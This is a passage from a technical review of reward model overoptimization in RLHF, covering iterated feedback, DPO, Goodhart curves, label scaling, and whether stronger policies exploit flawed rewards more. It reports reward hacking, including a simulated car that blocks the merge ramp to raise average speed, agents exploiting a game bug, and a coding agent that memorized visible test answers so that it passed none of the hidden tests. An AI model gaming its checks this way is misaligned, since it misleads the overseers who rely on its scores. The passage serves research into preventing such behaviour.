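Language-model developers had early success while updating the reward model much less often. Stiennon and colleagues kept it fixed while the policy trained, and people still preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023, which doesn't need a separate reward model and in its basic form learns from one fixed set of comparisons.

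Other developers collected new comparisons from their labellers in rounds, a method called iterated RLHF. In each round, labellers compare new responses from the latest policy, and developers then train a new reward model and a new policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, credit Bai and colleagues at Anthropic with first using the method, in 2022. The Anthropic team wanted to fix reward models that were unreliable at high scores, a problem it attributed to a lack of data on high-scoring responses. Meta also used rounds of new comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models.

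These projects differed in too many ways to show whether the new labels helped. Controlled comparisons exist, but researchers use "online" to mean either training the policy on responses it has just written or collecting new judgements of those responses for the reward model. The agents in the Atari experiments always learned from their own latest behaviour, and only the labels were frozen. Most language-model studies of online training instead keep the original labels and change where the responses come from.

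| Method | Responses the policy learns from | Source of the judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Atari agent with live labels | Its own, current | New comparisons throughout training |
| Atari agent with frozen labels | Its own, current | Old comparisons, through a reward model |
| DPO | A fixed dataset | The comparisons in that dataset |
| RLHF with one round of labels | Its own, current | Old comparisons, through a reward model |
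| Iterative DPO | Its own, from the latest round | Usually old comparisons, through a reward model |
| Iterated RLHF | Its own, current | New comparisons in each round |

### Fresh responses with old labels

DPO shows what can go wrong when a policy learns only from old responses. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, its loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

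where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ plays the same role as in the KL penalty. At the start the two policies are identical and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training makes the preferred response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. The loss falls to 0.626. It falls to exactly the same value if the preferred response becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The policy then gives the lost probability to other responses, which may be ones that nobody has judged.

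*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) constructs an extreme case with three responses and a single comparison, between the first two. Any policy that never gives the rejected response minimizes the DPO loss, even one that gives the third response, which the reference policy never gives, 90% of the time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, can't produce this policy, because its KL penalty rules out responses the reference policy never gives.

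Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, isolated the effect of fresh responses. They took four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations, and replaced the human labels with those of an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The offline policies trained directly on these comparisons. For the online policies, a smaller preference model learned from the same comparisons, then repeatedly chose the better of two responses that the current policy had just written. Online training therefore added no new information about the larger model's preferences. Both kinds of policy used the same loss, a close relative of DPO's.

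The online policies nevertheless reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, by a larger margin on summarization and helpfulness than on the other two. They used one fixed configuration, while the offline results came from a search over learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths. The win rate of both kinds of policy eventually fell as training moved them further from the starting policy.

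Tang and colleagues tested whether the online policies did better simply because they saw a wider variety of responses. They saved everything an online policy had trained on, shuffled it and trained a new policy on the result. The new policy did little better than one trained on the original offline dataset, except on chatbot conversations, where it came much closer to online training. Training on the same data in its original order reproduced the online run. A little shuffling did no harm, so the responses need not come from exactly the current policy, but they have to be close to what it would write at that point in training.

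Better responses did not make up for a lack of fresh ones. When Tang and colleagues built an offline dataset from the responses of a policy that had finished online training, a new policy trained on that dataset improved only slightly over its starting point. It did better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. But with a simpler loss that only imitates the better response, training on shuffled data matched online training, so the importance of data order depends partly on the loss.

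The offline policies correctly picked the preferred response in each pair of the original dataset 60–70% of the time, and the online policies did so slightly less than half the time. The online policies still wrote better responses, so learning to rank a fixed set of old responses is evidently a different skill from writing good new ones.

Xu and colleagues measured how much fresh responses help larger models, using an iterative version of DPO that generates new responses in each round. For dialogue, they choose the winners with a reward model trained on the existing comparisons, and for programming, with test cases. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the dialogue tasks and the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

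| Method | HH-RLHF dialogue: reward score | SafeRLHF: safe responses | SafeRLHF: relative helpfulness | CodeContests: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO scored higher than DPO on dialogue and safety, but the gain in dialogue depends on the judge. A separate reward model scored iterative DPO at 0.678 and DPO at 0.611. When GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the preferred ones in the dataset, both methods won 55% of the time. On CodeContests, iterative DPO trained on fresh programs with almost perfect labels and still did worse than the model it started from, while PPO improved on that model. Fresh responses therefore don't guarantee success, and the gap between iterative DPO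 and PPO must have other causes, such as the loss.

### Fresh labels on new responses

None of these online methods protects the policy from errors in the reward model. Tang and colleagues found that their small preference model agreed with the large one less often as the policy moved away from the original responses during an online run. Outputs also tend to become longer during RLHF, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) notes, so a reward model trained on short responses soon has to score long ones.

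Wolf and colleagues tested fresh feedback using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the gold model chose the better one, and a new 70-million-parameter reward model was trained on the choices. A 410-million-parameter policy was then trained against that reward model. In the main comparison, the policy restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model each round.

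One version of the experiment used only the 1,000 comparisons from the latest round. It is the closest language-model counterpart to the ablation by Christiano and colleagues, because only the policy that wrote the responses changed between rounds, while the number of labels and the starting policy stayed the same. By the fourth round, the reward model had become harder to exploit. The gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, whereas in the first round it had collapsed below zero once the KL passed about 200 nats.

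Keeping the old comparisons helped further. The policies scored highest when the reward model trained on all the rounds, though it then had four times as many labels. A mixture of 1,000 comparisons from all rounds did slightly better than the latest 1,000. This advantage fits the coverage argument from HalfCheetah, since a policy that starts again has to pass through both early and late kinds of response. Most of the benefit came within three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

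New labels did not fix a policy that had gone wrong. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the latest policy instead of starting again, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its responses had become less varied, and Casper and colleagues had warned that feedback has trouble correcting errors once a policy stops producing diverse alternatives. The Atari agents did recover from temporary exploits, perhaps because labellers saw the new behaviour while it was still developing, whereas Wolf and colleagues collected labels only after 6,000 training steps.

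Because human labels are expensive, researchers have looked for ways to update the reward model without them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* proposes retraining it on the policy's outputs, which one variant labels synthetically. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reimplemented this variant and found that it did worse than ordinary PPO in three of four tests. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the variant's summaries beat the reference summaries in 57.1% of comparisons, against 62.9% for PPO's. New responses seem to improve a reward model little without new human judgements.

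Ackermann and colleagues instead reuse the old labels. They argue that a reward model too simple to match human judgement everywhere has to compromise, and the best compromise for the starting policy's responses is generally not the best for a later policy's. More labels on the old responses would not fix this. Their method therefore gives more weight to comparisons between responses that the current policy $\pi$ has become more likely to write than the starting policy $\pi_1$:

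$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

After two such corrections, the win rate on the same summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. It is unclear how much of this gain came from a better reward model, because the method also changes the KL penalty to hold the policy near its most recent version instead of the original one. In a separate comparison with one run per method, ordinary PPO had a win rate of 59.6%, PPO with only the changed penalty 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The penalty alone accounts for about two thirds of that gain. The corrections also weighted the training pairs almost equally, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep training stable. Even a pair that had become a million times more likely would count only 1.4% more.

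The control finding *replicated in altered form*. On the control benchmarks, agents did poorly when the reward model was trained only on early labels. A language model can still improve against a frozen reward model while it moves some distance from its starting point. A pretrained policy already writes sensible responses, so even the first comparisons probably cover much of the behaviour that matters. If the policy moves far enough, it exploits the reward model, and labels on its newer responses delay the resulting collapse in performance.

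The evidence for fresh responses is broader, but it supports the different claim that a policy learns more from old labels if it trains on responses it might currently write. Only the experiment by Wolf and colleagues isolates the effect of fresh labels, and it used small models, a weak KL penalty and a simulated judge. Its 1,000-comparison version also had only four runs, while the others had eight. Repeating the experiment with human labellers would show whether the benefit persists when judgements are noisy and whether it justifies the cost of collecting new labels.

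## The rise and fall of true reward under optimization

When a policy trains against a frozen reward model, true reward usually rises before the policy starts to exploit the model's errors. Developers want to know how much they can optimize the policy before true reward begins to fall. Researchers studying small, artificial decision problems explained why a fall should be common, and language model researchers then measured how true reward falls as optimization continues. Both groups treat the fall as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

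### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, each of which people want more of, and a proxy reward that correctly values some of these attributes but omits the others. Resources are limited in this model, so an agent that keeps raising the attributes in the proxy must eventually take resources from the omitted ones.

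Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

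Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which uses up the whole budget and gives a true utility of 16. If an agent raises revenue and engagement evenly by lowering diversity and well-being, it passes through a state in which all four equal 5. True utility is then 20, the highest possible, but the proxy is only 10. The agent can still raise the proxy to 14.1 by reducing diversity and well-being to zero, which leaves true utility at 14.1 as well, lower than at the start. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, true utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

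They also prove that any incomplete proxy eventually makes people worse off without limit, whatever algorithm the agent uses, if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition tends to hold when each attribute becomes less valuable, or more costly, as the agent adds more of it.

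Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies: keeping the omitted attributes constant, or letting people revise the proxy at regular intervals. The second, which resembles live human feedback, guarantees an improvement only if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy. The theorem does not establish when the decline begins.

### The geometry of small decision problems

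In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often true reward rises and then falls as a proxy is optimized. They used gridworlds of up to 14 by 14 cells, similar grids with a cliff along one edge, tree-shaped problems and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew a true reward at random and created ten proxies at increasing distances from it by blending in more of a second random reward. They then computed policies that optimized each proxy more and more strongly. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for realistic tasks.

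Their explanation treats a policy's occupancy measure as a point in space, with one coordinate for how often the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. For any reward function, expected reward therefore rises steadily in one fixed direction, like height on a tilted plane. The environment limits which frequencies are possible, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces.

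An example with two coordinates shows how true reward can rise and then fall. Let $x$ and $y$ be changes in two frequencies since the start of training, with $x$ limited to 1 and $y$ to 2. The proxy reward is $x + y$ and the true reward is $x - y/2$. Steepest ascent on the proxy increases $x$ and $y$ equally. When both reach 1, the proxy is 2 and the true reward is 0.5. Since $x$ is now at its limit, only $y$ can increase further. When $y$ reaches 2, the proxy is 3 and the true reward is back to 0.

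More generally, if the proxy and true reward point less than 90 degrees apart, a policy that starts away from the faces gains true reward at first. Each time it reaches a face, it has to turn and follow it, and true reward may fall in the new direction. The proxy also rises more slowly after each turn. This explains why true reward is more likely to decline under stronger optimization and less likely to decline with a more accurate proxy.

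Karwowski and colleagues turned the slowdown into a rule for stopping early. Suppose a developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin(\theta) \times \text{length of the proxy's reward vector}.$$

In the example, the angle is 71.6 degrees and the reward vector (1, 1) has length 1.41, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the way to the corner and 1 per unit after it. The rule therefore stops training at the corner, where true reward peaks.

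The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but policies lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This happened because the rule stops training when any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even if the actual one would still rise. If the developer's bound on the angle is too small, the rule no longer protects against a decline. The rule also requires the occupancy measure, which for a language model would have a coordinate for every possible next token after every possible text.

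### Measuring the curve with a gold reward model

In early RLHF projects, language models often got worse after too much optimization, but measuring the effect precisely would have taken a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used it to score pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions, and always labeled the higher-scoring response as the preferred one. Of the resulting 100,000 comparisons, they kept 10% for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

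In the main experiments, a policy with 1.2 billion parameters was optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n, which involves no training: the policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger $n$ means stronger optimization, and a formula gives the distance from the starting policy:

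$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Gao and colleagues then scored the outputs with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and plotted the gain against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it bends downwards. Each method has its own pair of coefficients. This $\beta$ is fitted and is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty.

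For best-of-n with the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, true reward peaks at $d = \alpha / (2\beta) = 2$, which is a KL divergence of $d^2 = 4$ nats.

| Responses per prompt ($n$) | KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

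Most of the benefit comes from the first few responses. True reward falls much more slowly than it rises. It is only 5% below its peak at $n = 1{,}000$ and a third below at $n = 60{,}000$.

The two largest values of $n$ come from the strictest test in the paper. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, and the formula predicted the result. With coefficients like those in the table, nearly all of the decline would lie in the range they had not yet seen. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support. They tested how well it extrapolates from low to high KL, but they had already seen the high-KL data when they chose it. It also can't hold close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

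For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-n did, as measured by KL divergence. Best-of-n stays close to what the starting policy would write, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had noticed something similar with human judges, who rated summaries from best-of-n and PPO about equally at the same average proxy reward, even though the PPO policy had moved further. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the amount of optimization between methods, although it is a good measure within one method.

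Larger proxies did better. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ could be held constant across proxy sizes, while $\beta$ decreased smoothly as the proxy grew. Since the curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, a smaller $\beta$ makes the peak later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not help.

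Random error in the proxy can't fully explain these curves. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the proxy score would then be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. They compare this to the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

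The reinforcement learning formula also implies that the final gold score should rise by $\beta d \log k$ if developers split the same total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels for each. Going from one round to two would add $0.69\,\beta d$, and going from three to four only $0.29\,\beta d$. This prediction assumes that the coefficients stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. But it is consistent with the later experiment by Wolf and colleagues, in which most of the benefit came within three rounds.

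### Training without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. They ran each method at seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. As a stand-in for true reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

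For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference policy. Under a weak penalty, most models did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest models began to decline almost immediately. The largest showed little or no decline with IPO, whose loss aims for a fixed margin between the two responses instead of pushing them ever further apart. A correction that discouraged long summaries did not remove the decline, so the policies must have been exploiting more than length.

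Rafailov and colleagues also fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula to their win rates. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results support a hump-shaped curve in $d$ but don't show which of the two formulas is right.

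The cause may not be the same as in RLHF, because DPO can shift probability to responses that nobody has judged, while a PPO policy at least receives a score for each response it tries.

### The value of more labels

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the question that Gao and colleagues had left open, how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. They found that it grows roughly as

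$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL budget, the furthest that developers allow the policy to move.

They derived the law from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. No policy can then gain more than

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

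Each term in the minimum is a separate limit. A policy that moves $K$ nats from the reference policy can raise its average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of the true reward. The other limit comes from the labels. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. Even a developer who knew exactly how good each of these was could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the average.

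Additional labels therefore quickly become less useful. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1 and 1% of responses suit a given prompt. With 10,000 labeled comparisons, the gain is at most 3.26. Increasing the number of comparisons to 100,000 raises this limit by 0.64, to 3.90, and increasing it to a million raises the limit by only another 0.55, to 4.45.

More labels also have no effect on the limit unless the policy is allowed to move further. In this example, 10,000 comparisons justify a KL budget of about 5.3 nats. To benefit from ten times as many comparisons, a developer has to raise the budget by 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means drawing about ten times as many responses. Raising the budget without collecting more labels risks overoptimization.

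Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The pattern persisted when they added realistic noise that reversed a third of the labels.

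The experiment shows that returns diminish steeply, but it is less conclusive about the square root. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation, almost exactly as much as the square root did. Statistical tests favoured the square root only in the noise-free runs with the two larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts. The results therefore describe the value of covering more prompts, and more comparisons on the same prompts might be worth less. The law still needs to be tested with human labels and with policy training, since all the responses came from an unchanged policy.

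### Human judges and known answers

Both Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues measured true reward with another reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the method, explains that researchers usually make this gold model much larger than the proxy to mimic how human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully. But a large gold model can still score a worse answer higher. One prompt in Gao and colleagues' paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten responses, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole as a structural weakness that damages passing vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

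Errors of this kind could distort the curve in either direction. If the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, a policy can exploit both, and the gold score will keep rising after people would have noticed a decline. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between what the labels reward and what people want. The gold model may also be unreliable on unusual responses, so part of the measured fall could be an error in its scores.

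Stiennon and colleagues had already found a decline with human judges in 2020. They trained a series of summarization policies against an earlier version of their reward model, varying the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until higher proxy reward went together with lower human preference. The furthest policy in the series was about 250 nats from the starting point, whereas their finished policies had moved only 14 to 18 nats.

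They also had people judge best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, than when they used a reward model. So the worse proxy gave an earlier and lower peak with human judges, as smaller proxies did with the gold model.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) tested simulated judges more directly. Its experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model and used PPO, best-of-n and a third method that repeatedly trains on the best responses. When people supplied both the training comparisons and the final judgements, win rates rose and then fell as the proxy score increased. The same pattern appeared with a pool of 13 simulated judges, with a quarter of their training labels flipped at random. With a single GPT-4 judge, win rates did not decline, even though this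 judge agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% against 66%).

The GPT-4 judge rated choosing the best of 1,024 responses much higher than PPO, but people preferred PPO, with win rates of 55.1% for PPO and 50.7% for best-of-n. *AlpacaFarm* attributes the absence of a decline under GPT-4 to that judge's consistency, since contradictory labels produce a worse reward model, which is easier to exploit. But inconsistent labels can't be necessary for a decline, because the score from Gao and colleagues' gold model still fell even though its labels were consistent. With a consistent judge, the decline may begin too late for the experiment to detect. Either way, a curve measured with one judge doesn't reliably show where the peak lies for another.

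Questions with known answers can be scored without a judge. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason about legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers changed from right to wrong over the full training run and 4 changed from wrong to right. The answers also grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. If accuracy ever rose, it rose before step 15, when the policy had barely changed.

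A rise followed by a fall is therefore common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy whose only error is adding the same constant to every score still ranks all responses correctly, so best-of-n will never lower true reward. Depending on where the proxy's errors lie, true reward can also keep improving, decline from the start, or decline first and improve later. Most of the small decision problems showed no fall in true reward.

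The finding replicated in language models. True reward rose and then fell under several methods of optimization, whether it was measured by a gold reward model, GPT-4 or human judges. The formulas for this curve have less support than its general shape, because neither Stiennon and colleagues nor *AlpacaFarm* tested them on human judgements. Until someone does, developers who want to know where the peak lies for a particular reward model will have to ask people to compare outputs at several levels of optimization.

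## Whether more capable policies exploit a flawed reward more

The point where true reward starts to fall shows how far developers can optimize a given policy. But developers also replace policies with more capable ones, often keeping much the same reward, and a more capable policy might find flaws that its predecessor missed. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) found that this often happens in simulators, sometimes abruptly. Results for language models are mixed, partly because researchers have measured both capability and exploitation in different ways.

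### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

Pan and colleagues used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among others that follow a model of human driving. In a simulated COVID epidemic, based on data from Austin, Texas, the policy raises, lowers or maintains the level of social distancing each day. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the policy chooses an insulin dose every five minutes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots enemies.

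Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards by hand for these environments. Some proxies give one goal too little weight, some replace a goal with a related quantity, and one measures the right quantity in only part of the road network. They then trained policies of many sizes on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

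| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall as policies grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Too small a weight on health | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
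| Riverraid | Too small a weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

True reward fell as policies became more capable in five of the nine cases. In one of the other four, greater capability raised it. The proxy in that case, from the game Riverraid, rewarded the plane for surviving and penalized shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger policies steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which earn points. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that stops the plane at the start of a level.

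Two of the five declines depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the diabetes simulator, larger policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. At those prices the larger policy's treatment cost more, but many patients would still prefer it. In the epidemic simulation, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. Its true reward fell because imposing restrictions before the public sees much illness is politically damaging.

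Pan and colleagues also varied capability in ways other than network size. Finer control over the cars' acceleration lowered true reward while proxy reward stayed about the same. More testing for infections, which gives the policy better information, lowered true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that underweights smooth movement first raised true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not caused such a decline. So even in these simulators, training a policy for longer can have a different effect from giving it more parameters.

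### A sudden shift on the highway

The clearest sudden drop came from a task in which cars join a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller policies let the self-driving car merge, which slows the traffic behind it a little. Larger policies stop the car on the ramp so that it never merges.

An invented example shows why stopping can increase a reward based on average speed. Suppose 20 cars each have 1,100 metres to cover. If the self-driving car merges and everyone travels at 22 metres per second, the average commute is 50 seconds. If it waits on the ramp until the simulation ends after 300 seconds, the other 19 cars can travel at 25 metres per second and arrive in 44 seconds. Average speed rises from 22 to 23.75 metres per second, but the average commute rises from 50 to 56.8 seconds.

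There is little middle ground between merging and not merging, which probably explains why true reward dropped suddenly at a certain policy size. Pan and colleagues call such a shift a phase transition and point out that it is hard to predict from the trend among smaller policies. Checking whether the two rewards usually agree isn't a reliable warning either, because in most of the cases they examined, though not in the highway task, proxy and true reward were positively correlated even for policies that exploited the proxy.

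They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of three detectors scored below 60% on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

### Larger policies against a learned reward model

Gao and colleagues asked a similar question using a gold reward model, optimizing policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. If the larger policy were better at finding the proxy's errors, its gold score should peak at a lower KL divergence than the smaller policy's, and its proxy score should exceed its gold score by more.

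The larger policy did not exploit the proxy reward more than the smaller one. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. During reinforcement learning, the larger policy moved less from its starting point in the same number of steps.

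Best-of-n makes this result easier to understand. If n is 16, the proxy picks one of 16 responses whichever policy writes them, so the amount of selection is the same. The larger policy provides better responses to choose from. Gao and colleagues suggest something similar may hold for reinforcement learning, where a larger policy may mainly provide a better starting distribution.

Gao and colleagues compared only two model sizes, which differed fivefold, a much smaller range than Pan and colleagues tested. They couldn't have detected a threshold above the larger size. They also considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately and warned that their results might not hold for models that can.

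In later work, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) also found that larger policies gained less. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, they trained policies with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters while keeping the reward model's size fixed, and the larger policies improved less on reasoning tasks. This could mean that larger policies have less left to learn or that they exploit the reward model more. Only the measurements by Gao and colleagues separate these explanations, and they cover a narrow range of sizes.

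### Software tests as a flawed reward

Coding agents are a closer parallel to the simulators, because a software test suite is also a hand-written reward that may leave something out. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests then checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. The visible pass rate is the proxy reward, the hidden pass rate stands in for true reward, and the difference between them is the measure of reward hacking.

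Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models, as ranked by a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their visible and hidden pass rates was smaller. The gap grew with program length. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, although length explained only a fifth of the variation.

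This looks like the opposite of the simulator result, but the gap also includes ordinary failure. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found few deliberate exploits. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but failed in combination, and weaker models did this more. In a follow-up experiment that added visible tests for combinations of features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, as expected if the agent had lacked only the right incentive. On a compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent could not satisfy all the tests at once.

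More search sometimes made the results worse. In one run on the compiler task, an agent wrote a genuine program that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure instead selected a version that had memorized the visible answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same model wrote both versions, so the drop on the hidden tests came from choosing candidates by their proxy score, as in best-of-n.

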